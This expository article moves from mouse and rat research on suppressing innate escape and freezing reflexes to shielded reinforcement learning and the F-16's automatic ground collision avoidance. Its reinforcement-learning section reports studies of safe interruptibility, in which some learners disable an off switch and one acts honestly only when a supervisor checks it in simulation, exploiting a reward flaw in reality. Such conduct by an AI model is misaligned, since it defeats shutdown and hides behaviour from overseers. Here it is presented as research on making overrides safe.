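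All these mice were males that had lived alone for at least two days, which makes mice flee more reliably. Males that had lived in a group in a large pen fled on 58% of trials, compared with 94% for males that had lived alone in the same pen. Mice can also learn much faster in other experiments. In *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, most groups of mice responded to between 10% and 40% of shadows by the fourth or fifth presentation, and they remembered what they had learned the next day. Females aged 120 days still responded to 60% to 80% of shadows. How persistent the reflex is therefore depends partly on the age, sex and housing of the mice.

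### Why fleeing gets in the way

A mouse that flees misses the experience that would correct the reflex, and the barrier makes it stay long enough to get it. But a lack of experience can't be the whole explanation. Before the barrier training, Lenzi and colleagues gave some mice three ordinary tests with the shelter available, and these mice fled every time. The team then trained them behind the barrier like the others and tested them again.

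| Ordinary tests before training | Mice | Escapes after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 of 30 trials (3%) |
| About a day before | 6 | 4 of 18 trials (22%) |
| Less than 12 minutes before | 6 | 13 of 18 trials (72%) |

The mice in the bottom row learned far less than those in the top row, even though they saw more harmless shadows overall and just as many from behind the wall, where they couldn't flee. Lenzi and colleagues suggest that fleeing may strengthen the escape pathway for a while, which would block the learning. Seeing a dark shadow doesn't seem to block it alone, since mice that saw only full-contrast shadows behind the wall learned well.

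The recently tested mice had also just explored the box and found the shelter, so knowing about a way out might have made them keep fleeing. This is probably not the main reason, because four mice trained with a shelter present never fled in later tests. But four mice is a very small sample, and nobody has yet properly separated the two explanations.

The block isn't permanent, whatever its cause. Mederos and colleagues found that mice with access to a shelter stopped fleeing after several days of exposure to shadows.

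### Which parts of the brain the learning needs

Evans and colleagues had shown that mice can flee from a shadow without their visual cortex. Mederos and colleagues asked whether mice can learn to stop fleeing without it. The team studied the *higher visual areas*, parts of the cortex next to the primary visual cortex that combine what an animal sees with information about its surroundings and past experience.

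These areas connect to the superior colliculus, which helps launch the escape. They also connect to the *ventrolateral geniculate nucleus* (below, "the relay"), a small region deep in the brain that also receives signals from the eye. Most of the relay's cells inhibit other cells, including those in the colliculus.

The team genetically altered cells so that light from an implanted fibre would silence them, or so that they would die. After the barrier training, the researchers tested each mouse with six to ten full-contrast shadows. In the table, $P$ is the probability, if the intervention had no effect, of a difference at least as large as the one observed.

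| Intervention | Treated mice | Control mice | Behaviour after training | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence higher visual areas during training | 7 | 6 | Kept fleeing | 0.003 |
| Silence higher visual areas after training | 8 | 6 | Rarely fled | 0.222 |
| Silence their connections to the relay during training | 11 | 8 | Kept fleeing | 0.003 |
| Silence their connections to the colliculus during training | 6 | 8 | Rarely fled | 0.856 |
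| Silence the primary visual cortex's connections to the relay during training | 7 | 8 | Rarely fled | 0.973 |
| Destroy relay cells with input from higher visual areas before training | 11 | 7 | Fled more than controls | 0.039 |
| Destroy relay cells with input from the primary visual cortex before training | 7 | 7 | Rarely fled | 0.886 |

Mice therefore need the higher visual areas while they are learning, but not once they have learned. They failed to learn without the connection from these areas to the relay, but learned without the direct connection to the colliculus, even though the direct connection looks like the obvious route for controlling escape. The team got a similar result when it repeated the comparison using a drug to silence the same connections. The higher visual areas were also necessary when mice learned slowly with access to the shelter, so their role doesn't depend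 on the barrier.

Experiments with groups of this size can detect a large effect but may miss a small one. For example, silencing the higher visual areas after training could have brought back a few escapes without producing a clear difference between the eight treated mice and the six controls.

### How the relay holds escape down

The team next recorded from individual relay cells as mice learned. They analysed only the first 0.3 seconds after each shadow appeared. The mice took 1.73 seconds on average to start running, so the recordings mostly reflected what the mice saw rather than how they moved. Relay cells excited by the higher visual areas responded more strongly to the shadow after learning, even when the team silenced the input from those areas. The other relay cells showed no clear change on average. Mice whose cells changed earlier stopped fleeing earlier.

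The cells seem to respond more strongly because they receive less inhibition, which probably comes from nearby cells. During training, signals from the eye and the higher visual areas reach them together, which appears to make them release *endocannabinoids*, chemicals that many brain cells use to adjust their inputs. These travel back to the endings of the inhibitory cells, which then release less of their inhibitory chemical for a long time.

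Several experiments support this account. The team used drugs in the relay to block the receptor that helps start the process (15 mice), the production of endocannabinoids (6 mice) or the receptor they act on (7 mice). After training, each group fled more than the 13 mice given saline did ($P \le 0.001$). A drug that imitates endocannabinoids stopped untrained mice from fleeing, and the effect lasted a long time.

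The team also recorded from relay cells in brain slices. Cells from five trained mice received inhibitory signals less often than cells from four untrained mice ($P = 0.002$), but the signals were about equally strong in both groups. This would be expected if the inhibitory nerve endings released their neurotransmitter less readily.

A small calculation shows why the higher visual areas might be necessary only during learning. Let $e$ be the signal that the relay receives from the eye, $c$ the signal from the higher visual areas, and $w$ the inhibition from nearby cells. The relay's activity is $r$, and it counts against the threat level $T$ in the rule for escape:

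$$r = \max(0,\ e + c - w), \qquad \text{flee if } T - r > \theta$$

With invented numbers, let $e = 2$, $c = 1$, $T = 4$ and the threshold $\theta = 3.5$.

1. Before training, $w = 3$, so $r = 0$. The remaining threat is 4, and the mouse flees.
2. Training lowers $w$ to 1, so $r = 2$. The remaining threat is 2, and the mouse stays.
3. Silencing the higher visual areas now sets $c$ to 0, so $r = 1$. The remaining threat is 3, and the mouse still stays.
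4. Silencing the relay sets $r$ to 0. The remaining threat is 4 again, and the mouse flees.

Without the higher visual areas, $w$ would not fall during training. Mederos and colleagues built a similar simulation, with two groups of inhibitory cells, one of which inhibits the other less as the mouse learns.

### The escape reflex remains

Step 4 corresponds to an experiment in which the team used light to silence the relay in nine trained mice. The mice fled from the shadow again while the light was on ($P = 0.0057$) and stopped fleeing when it went off ($P = 0.0020$). The light made no difference in seven control mice whose relay cells did not respond to it. The escape circuit still worked after training, and the relay had to stay active to suppress it.

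This test shows that the reflex survives, but not that the relay stores the memory. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, found that silencing the relay lowers the threshold for escape, so silencing it might make any mouse more likely to flee, trained or not. Mederos and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they targeted only the relay cells with input from the higher visual areas. Activating these cells stopped six untrained mice from fleeing ($P = 0.004$). This result and the lasting change in the slices make a good case that the relay stores at least part of the memory.

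Sonja Hofer, who led the research, says in Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover brain mechanism that helps overcome fear* (2025) that the relay, not the visual cortex, stores these memories. Other areas may store some of them too. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that repeated harmless shadows also weakened responses in the colliculus and the periaqueductal gray. When the experimenters then paired the shadow with a shock, the mice's defensive behaviour quickly returned, but the responses in these two areas did not. The renewed fear, unlike the original reflex, depended on a group of cells in the hippocampus. A mouse can apparently learn to fear the shadow again without undoing all of the earlier change.

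### What the mouse has learned to ignore

A wild mouse that learns to ignore dark shapes overhead might not live long, depending on how broadly it applies what it has learned. Lenzi and colleagues showed that the learning didn't extend to a noise or a cricket, but neither resembles a hawk. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* describes the reduced fear as generalising.

Other species differ in how widely they generalise this learning. Lenzi and colleagues cite pied flycatchers that stopped reacting to a dummy owl in one place but reacted again when it appeared elsewhere. Gerbils, in contrast, got used to a type of visual threat and generalised across its features. A mouse that learned as the flycatchers did would risk not fleeing only in places where nothing bad had happened.

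Nobody has tested trained mice with a real bird of prey. The barrier experiments used one kind of shadow on a screen, and both teams worked at the same institute. In The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses*, the neuroscientist Stefanos Stagkourakis, who was not involved in the 2025 study, calls it a good benchmark and suggests extending it to other threats and senses. If a narrow escape restores fear as quickly as a shock does, a wild mouse that had mistakenly learned to ignore a predator could soon start fleeing again.

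### Rats that have to stop freezing

For the mice, fleeing was unnecessary but did little harm. *Active Avoidance Learning Requires Prefrontal Suppression of Amygdala-Mediated Defensive Reactions* (Moscarello and LeDoux, 2013) studied rats whose fixed response kept them in danger. Each rat was in a chamber with two halves. A tone played for up to 15 seconds, followed by a shock to the feet. If the rat crossed to the other half during the tone, the tone stopped and no shock came. But once rats have learned to expect a shock after a tone, they freeze when they hear it and can't cross while frozen.

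The rats had 30 of these trials a day for five days. Before training, Moscarello and LeDoux had damaged the *infralimbic cortex*, an area of the prefrontal cortex, in eight of them. These rats froze more ($P = 0.002$) and avoided fewer shocks ($P = 0.001$) than eight rats that had sham surgery. They had crossed the chamber about as often as the others before training began, so the damage had not simply made them less active. Damage to the central amygdala, which drives freezing, had the opposite effect. On the first day, seven rats with this damage froze less and avoided more shocks than seven controls.

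Moscarello and LeDoux also used a drug to switch off the infralimbic cortex temporarily. Rats given the drug before the first session froze more and avoided less over all five days, so the area helps with learning. Trained rats given it before the fifth session got worse that day and recovered the next. They still needed the infralimbic cortex to hold their freezing down, whereas the mice no longer needed the higher visual areas once they had learned.

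Freezing could have become permanent, because a rat that never crosses never discovers that crossing prevents the shock. The shock probably helped them learn this. Rats with a working infralimbic cortex crossed within about a second of the shock starting, and crossing turned it off, so they got some experience of crossing even when they had frozen through the tone.

*Heterogeneity in signaled active avoidance learning* describes rats that learn avoidance slowly and freeze more than others, and reports that damage to the central amygdala reduces their freezing and restores avoidance. This fits the idea that freezing kept them from learning, although differences in the circuits between the amygdala and prefrontal cortex might also explain their slow learning.

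It is less clear why freezing fades in the others. Bolles thought that the shock punishes freezing, but other researchers doubt that punishment can reduce it. Moscarello and LeDoux think freezing fades because the animal gains control over the shock, but their experiments can't rule out Bolles's explanation. Trained rats still froze little when the tone played in a different chamber where they couldn't cross, and they froze more when the infralimbic cortex was switched off.

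*Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* notes that freezing can return abruptly when experimenters block a learned way of avoiding a shock. This seems to conflict with the low freezing in the second chamber. One possible reason for the difference is that those rats had never had a way out in that chamber, so they had not lost one. Both results suggest that avoidance training leaves the capacity to freeze intact.

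### Newer evidence on the prefrontal cortex

Recent work supports a role for the infralimbic cortex but complicates the account of how it works. Ho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Infralimbic parvalbumin neural activity facilitates cued threat avoidance*, used a similar task with mice to study infralimbic cells that inhibit their neighbours. The cells became more active as the mice crossed to avoid a shock, although the researchers had expected them to be quiet during successful avoidance. Their activity did not rise when the mice crossed to get water. The link between the cells' activity and movement appeared after a single shock, long before the mice had learned to avoid shocks reliably.

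Ho and colleagues then silenced the cells for two seconds during the tone in eight mice and compared them with five controls. The treated mice froze for longer and avoided fewer shocks ($P = 0.0058$), but they crossed for water as readily as before. The effect began on the first silenced trial and disappeared on the first trial without silencing, so the cells help control freezing as it happens. Silencing inhibitory cells should let their neighbours fire more, yet the mice froze for longer, so freezing can't simply decrease as overall activity in the infralimbic cortex rises. Ho and colleagues suggest that the inhibitory cells shape their neighbours' activity, perhaps by coordinating its timing.

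In *Suppressing fear in the presence of a safety cue* (2023), Ng, Pollock and colleagues found that rats need signals from the infralimbic cortex to the central amygdala to suppress fear when a cue indicates safety. Moscarello and LeDoux had proposed the same pathway, but the 2023 task did not involve avoidance.

The infralimbic cortex isn't necessary for every kind of avoidance. *Active avoidance requires inhibitory signaling in the rodent prelimbic prefrontal cortex* describes a task in which rats avoid a shock by stepping onto a platform. Earlier work had found that switching off the infralimbic cortex did not impair this avoidance. Switching off the neighbouring prelimbic area did impair it, without changing how much the rats froze. In Moscarello and LeDoux's task, damage to the prelimbic area made no difference. A rat that has reached the platform can freeze there safely, which may be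 why the platform task depends less on suppressing the reflex.

The central amygdala can also promote avoidance as well as interfere with it. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, found that rats need it for a tone that predicts a shock to increase avoidance they have already learned. Damaging it may help a rat that freezes too much, but it also makes warnings less effective at prompting the rat to act.

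## Reinforcement learners whose actions are overridden

In trained mice, the escape reflex still works, but cells elsewhere in the brain suppress it. Engineers can create a similar conflict in software by adding a fixed override to a learner, and they know exactly what the learner records when the override fires. Suppose the learner chooses to drive forward, the override brakes instead, and a reward follows. The algorithm can credit that reward to driving forward or to braking. This choice strongly influences whether the learner comes to avoid the override, act as if it didn't exist, or depend on it.

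### Shields

A *shield* is an override that a program derives from a formal safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other is a safety filter that acts after the learner has chosen.

To build a shield, a designer supplies the safety rule and a rough model of how the world can respond to each action. A program then treats safety as a game against the world and finds every state from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the world does. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of that set.

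One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield doesn't let the valve open above 93 litres, because from 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. When the water runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen. The program calculated both limits from the safety rule and a model of the tank, so they are only as reliable as the model. If a pipe delivered 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow despite the shield.

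In one of the original experiments, a Q-learning robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another agent that circled the centre. The program computed the shield in 0.6 seconds. Shielded robots never crashed and tended to learn faster than unshielded ones. In some versions, the robot ranked three actions instead of proposing one, and the shield executed the first safe action. Only robots that ranked their actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best route.

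Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to treat an action that the shield rejects. The algorithm can punish it, which teaches the learner that the action is bad without exposing it to danger, but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action. Alternatively, the algorithm can give the rejected action the reward that its replacement earned. The learner then has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, because it looks as good as the safe one. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

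Later work has mostly tried to make shields easier to build when the designer doesn't know the world well. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) derives shields from proofs that contain unknown quantities, which the system estimates as it runs. Its safety guarantee limits the chance of failure in each episode, and these chances add up over training. A limit of one in a million per episode becomes one in a thousand over a thousand episodes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a model of the world from the learner's own data and keeps revising the shield. This creates a new conflict, because the learner has to try some of the blocked actions to find out whether the shield is too strict.

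*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates one of the ready-made shielding tools now available, comparing shielded and unshielded agents over five runs each. Near a pool of lava, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely slipped in. The unshielded agents eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept slipping in throughout training. In a chase game, the unshielded agents never learned to evade their pursuer.

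### Learning rules and overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed overrides in general. The standard model of a reinforcement learner's world, a *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probability of reaching each next state. They add one function to it:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

A *modified-action Markov decision process* extends the standard Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without an override, this is the probability that the policy chooses $a$. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, the model covers both a shield that checks only the current proposed action and a supervisor who tests the policy elsewhere before letting it act. It also covers unwanted changes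 to actions, such as those caused by a damaged motor.

How a learner responds to the override depends on the condition its algorithm is designed to satisfy. Some algorithms try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward. *Evolution strategies*, for example, repeatedly make small random changes to a policy. Such a learner fully accounts for the override because it affects the rewards being compared.

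Q-learning, which OBELIX used, works towards the *Bellman optimality equation*:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next action, even if the override would block that next action. If the algorithm credits rewards to the actions that were executed, it therefore learns the best policy for a world without the override.

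*Sarsa* is a close relative that replaces the best next action with a single next action $a'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\bigl[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

When actions can be overridden, $a'$ can be either the next action the policy proposes or the next action the agent executes. Langlois and Everitt call the first version *virtual Sarsa*, and it gives the same result as Q-learning. The second, *empirical Sarsa*, accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the action being chosen now. It may also have no stable solution, in which case its policy never settles.

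Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning, which is *off-policy*, even though it learns *on-policy*, from the actions of its current policy, as Sarsa does. The difference therefore can't be due to whether an algorithm learns on-policy or off-policy, which is how earlier researchers had explained it.

### A long path and a short one

An agent chooses between two paths. The long path always gives a reward of 8. The short path leads to a gap, where continuing gives 10 and turning back gives 0. At the gap, the agent always proposes to continue, but a reflex turns it back half the time. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$).

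A Q-learner that credits executed actions learns, correctly, that at the gap going on is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. It then values the short path from the fork at 10, the higher of the two, which would be right only if the agent could always take the better action. So it takes the short path and earns 5 on average. More experience doesn't help, because both action estimates are already accurate.

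Empirical Sarsa values the short path using the action the agent then executes at the gap. That action is worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the short path's estimated value is 5 and the agent takes the long path.

| Learner | Value given to the short path | Path taken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, crediting executed actions | 10 | Short | 5 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | Short | 5 |
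| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | Long | 8 |
| Q-learning, crediting proposed actions | 5 | Long | 8 |
| Evolution strategies | 5 | Long | 8 |

The fourth row differs from the first only in which action the algorithm records. If it records "go on" even when the reflex turned the agent back, going on yields a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and Q-learning learns as if the reflex were a feature of the gap.

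Earning 8 is better than earning 5 as long as the reflex stays and the agent can't tamper with it. But suppose a button at the fork disables the reflex, and pressing it subtracts 1 from the reward. Empirical Sarsa learns to press the button because it can then take the short path and get 9 instead of 8. The Q-learner in the first row already values the short path at 10, which makes it lose reward but also gives it no reason to disable the reflex.

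### Robots in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, wanted this second property. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that learns from these shutdowns has more reason to stay indoors, even though its owner would rather have it outside in dry weather.

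"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims for a learner that eventually behaves as if it will never be interrupted again. The paper treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in its world. It proves that Q-learning then has the desired property and that Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains the property if its update uses a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption imposed, which is the same idea as virtual Sarsa. The paper also proves a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer could simulate.

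They left open whether methods that search directly for good policies could be made safe to interrupt as easily. Langlois and Everitt show that such methods are not safe to interrupt by default, at least when they simply maximise total reward.

### A supervisor, an off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small world whose reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. The reward for completing the task as intended is 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is about to act in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives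 a penalty of 3.

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The averages below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten rule.

| Learner | Where it chooses to act | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
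| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Empirical Sarsa instead avoids the situation that triggers the override. Evolution strategies learned to evade detection, because the supervisor checks only what the policy does in simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the best, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward function is flawed. The world has only three states and the agent can directly observe whether it is in a simulation, so the experiment shows what these learning rules favour but not how easily a learner would find such a strategy in a more complicated setting.

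They also used two small grid worlds based on earlier ones by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. Each algorithm chose badly in one world because it either accounts for changes to its actions in both worlds or in neither. To do well in both, an agent would have to leave the off switch in place as a safeguard and avoid the whisky as a kind of self-harm.

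A designer can handle both the whisky and the off switch correctly by choosing which action the algorithm records in each case. If it records the move the drunken agent intended, the stumbling counts as part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. For the off switch, it can go on recording executed actions. This works only when the override depends on the currently proposed action, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

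Learned overrides can make mistakes, and Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which a learner came to exploit errors in a learned action filter.

### When the reflex always fires

The results for Q-learning and Sarsa depend on the agent executing every action in every state again and again. It does so in the two-path example because the reflex lets it through the gap half the time. If the reflex always turns it back, the agent never goes on, and the value of going on stays at the programmer's initial setting. If that setting is 0, the agent takes the long path, which looks like caution but reflects no knowledge of what lies beyond the gap. If it is 20, the Q-learner keeps returning to the gap and earns nothing.

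A learner can't use random exploration to find out what a blocked action would do, because the reflex replaces randomly chosen actions too. Orseau and Armstrong instead let interruptions fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. The probability has to shrink slowly. In one of their schedules, it is $c/\ln t$ at step $t$, where $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the failures but also slows the learning. Letting a reflex fail occasionally for the sake of learning is tolerable when the reflex brings a warehouse robot in from the rain, but not when it keeps a robot from driving off a cliff.

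The theory therefore does not cover a perfect shield, and what the learner would do without the shield depends on incidental details of its design. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and all values start at 0. The safe actions soon have negative values, while the blocked action, which the agent has never executed, still has a value of 0. If someone removes the shield, the agent immediately takes the previously blocked action because it has the highest value. A neural network has no separate starting value for each action, so its estimate for a blocked action comes from what it has learned about similar actions and may be too high or too low.

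### Taking the shield away

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a shield can be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or kept as a monitor if that policy has no guarantees. Recent evidence favours keeping the shield unless training included something to replace it.

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. During training, a filter made the smallest correction that would prevent a collision. The researchers then removed the filter and tested each method in 300 episodes.

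| Training method, always with the filter on | Episodes with a collision after removal | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100% |
| Soft actor-critic with safety penalties | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 95.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning plus imitation of the filter | 0% | 93.4% |
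| Imitation of the filter alone | 0% | 93.2% |

Soft actor-critic trains a critic network, which estimates how good each action is, and an actor network, which proposes actions that the critic rates highly, including ones the robot has never executed. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute its failure to the filter, which hid the consequences of unsafe proposals and so led the critic to overvalue them. Implicit Q-learning evaluates only actions that the robots executed, and it did far better. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evaluating only executed actions.

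Penalizing the robots for proposing unsafe actions more than halved collisions, but the robots nearly stopped reaching their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues think the penalties discouraged every route through a crowded crossing, because every route passes close to something.

Imitation made the biggest difference. The team generated artificial situations in which robots were about to collide, computed the filter's response to each, and trained the policy to copy it. The reflex supplied the right action, as it did for Porr and Wörgötter's robots, but here no robot had to get into danger first. Zero collisions in 300 episodes is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1%. Imitation doesn't fully explain the lower share of robots reaching their goals, since only 95% reached them even with the filter on.

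The filter had also kept dangerous situations out of the training data. When the team tested the policies with sixteen robots instead of three, those trained without imitation collided in every episode, regardless of algorithm, while those trained with imitation collided in 2% to 13% of episodes.

Something similar happens with *action masks*, which remove impossible or unsafe actions from a learner's list before it chooses, as a shield placed before the choice does. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, gave a theoretical justification for masks and also tested what happens when they are removed after training. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, report that policies trained with masks collapse without them in the games Craftax and MiniHack.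 A learner that never considers an invalid action gets no practice in recognizing when that action is invalid.

Training without masks has its own cost. If an agent keeps trying to descend stairs where there are none, each failure makes it less likely to try again, and because one network controls its behaviour everywhere, it also becomes less likely to descend when it finally reaches a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of choosing the action there is at most

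$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ is the suppression that has built up. With ten actions and $K = 5$, the probability falls from 10% to less than 0.07%. Penalties for dangerous actions could do the same, so that an agent punished for jumping near a cliff also stops jumping over puddles.

One solution was to train the agent with the mask while also teaching its network to predict which actions the mask would allow. When this learned prediction replaced the true mask as the override, performance fell only from 43.9 to 43.2.

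A learner can come to depend so completely on a mask that training fails even while the mask is on. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes an agent that learned quickly under a mask for about 1.5 million steps. Its policy then put all of its probability on a single invalid move. The mask removed that move, none of the remaining moves had any probability, and training failed.

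### Proposed or executed

Practice is divided on whether to credit the action the policy proposed or the one that was executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training the critic on executed actions, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that were never taken. It also warns that a policy trained this way may rely on the filter. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains the critic on executed actions, and adds a penalty for proposals that need correcting so that the filter intervenes less as training goes on.

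*FAITH* (2026) credits the action its task policy proposed with whatever reward followed, even if the filter changed the action, and adds no safety term to the reward. The filter stays on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why this can work. If a perfect filter is treated as part of the environment, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem in which no action it proposes can do harm, and a standard algorithm can still find the highest reward that any safe policy could earn.

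Neither kind of credit teaches the learner what an unsafe action would do without the filter. Crediting proposals overvalues the unsafe action, and crediting executed actions gives it no value based on experience. This may not matter if the filter will stay on, and crediting proposals has the advantage that the learner takes the corrections into account. If the filter will be removed, the learner needs another source of information about danger, such as imitation.

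Crediting the proposed action with the reward can also slow learning. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem *action aliasing*. Suppose the highest safe speed near a wall is 1. Proposals of 2, 5 and 10 all lead to a speed of 1 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 2 was the closest. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At 0.1 per unit of speed, the penalties would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, which would push the learner towards 1. Markgraf and colleagues review earlier studies in which proportional penalties often worked better than fixed penalties or none.

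They also examined a third option, which builds the correction into the policy itself so that the learner can calculate how changing its proposal would change the executed action. Near the wall, proposals of 9 and 10 lead to the same speed, so the calculation gives the learner no direction in which to improve. In their experiments, this aliasing did more harm to the third option than to treating the filter as part of the world. With a suitable penalty, though, the third option could match or beat that approach.

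Designers can avoid the question of credit by training the agent without a shield and adding one only at deployment, but then the policy has not adapted to the overrides. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most such shields wait until the agent is about to do something unsafe and may then force it into safe but inefficient behaviour. The Q-learner on the short path is inefficient for the same reason, because it goes all the way to the gap before the reflex turns it back.

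A filter that learns to recognise danger can also have gaps in its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes filters whose critic is trained only on the cautious actions of a safety policy. In use, the filter has to evaluate the actions of a task policy, such as one that drags a bag along a table, and the critic's training data contains few examples of what those actions lead to.

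## Automatic ground avoidance in aircraft

A fighter pilot can pass out in a hard turn and, if the nose is pointing down, an undamaged jet may fly into the ground. This can also happen when a pilot is awake but has lost track of which way is up, or is concentrating on a target. The Air Force calls these accidents *controlled flight into terrain*. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, they account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

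Since 2014, many F-16s have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes over when a crash is imminent. Like the shields in the previous section, it is a fixed override, but the learned policy it overrides is a human pilot's. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that the system contains no machine learning.

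Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this wasn't enough because the systems were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly.

### Predict, compare, pull up

Gahan (2019), in *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft*, describes how the F-16's system works:

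1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began almost immediately, allowing half a second for delays and errors.
2. It compares this path with a stored map of ground heights. It repeats both steps 12 times a second, so a jet flying at 200 metres per second travels about 17 metres between checks.
3. About five seconds before it would take over, two arrowheads appear on the pilot's display and move towards each other.
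4. If the pilot does nothing and the recovery path is about to meet the terrain, the arrowheads touch. The system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal.
5. When the aircraft is climbing steeply enough to clear the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

The system checks the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery rather than its current path. A pilot can therefore dive straight at a hillside without triggering it, as long as a pull-up would still clear the terrain.

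The F-16's system always rolls the aircraft level and pulls up, even if a turn would take it through a gap in the hills, and it does not adjust the throttle. This manoeuvre suits a fighter, which can climb steeply. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that slower, less powerful aircraft climb poorly but can turn quickly, so they need at least three escape manoeuvres.

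Gahan tested a system with five escape paths on a Learjet. It predicted each path up to 30 seconds ahead and took over only when all of them led into the ground, choosing the one that would reach the ground last. The predictions were less accurate than the specification required. At the fastest update rate, though, the aircraft cleared the terrain in every case tested, and the system did not tend to intervene needlessly.

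### Why it acts so late

The designers ranked the system's three requirements from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose.

An automatic ground avoidance system must first do no harm, because a system that can take over an aircraft can also crash it. If the system can't verify its sensor readings, it switches itself off, since a pull-up based on incorrect attitude data could fly a safe aircraft into the ground.

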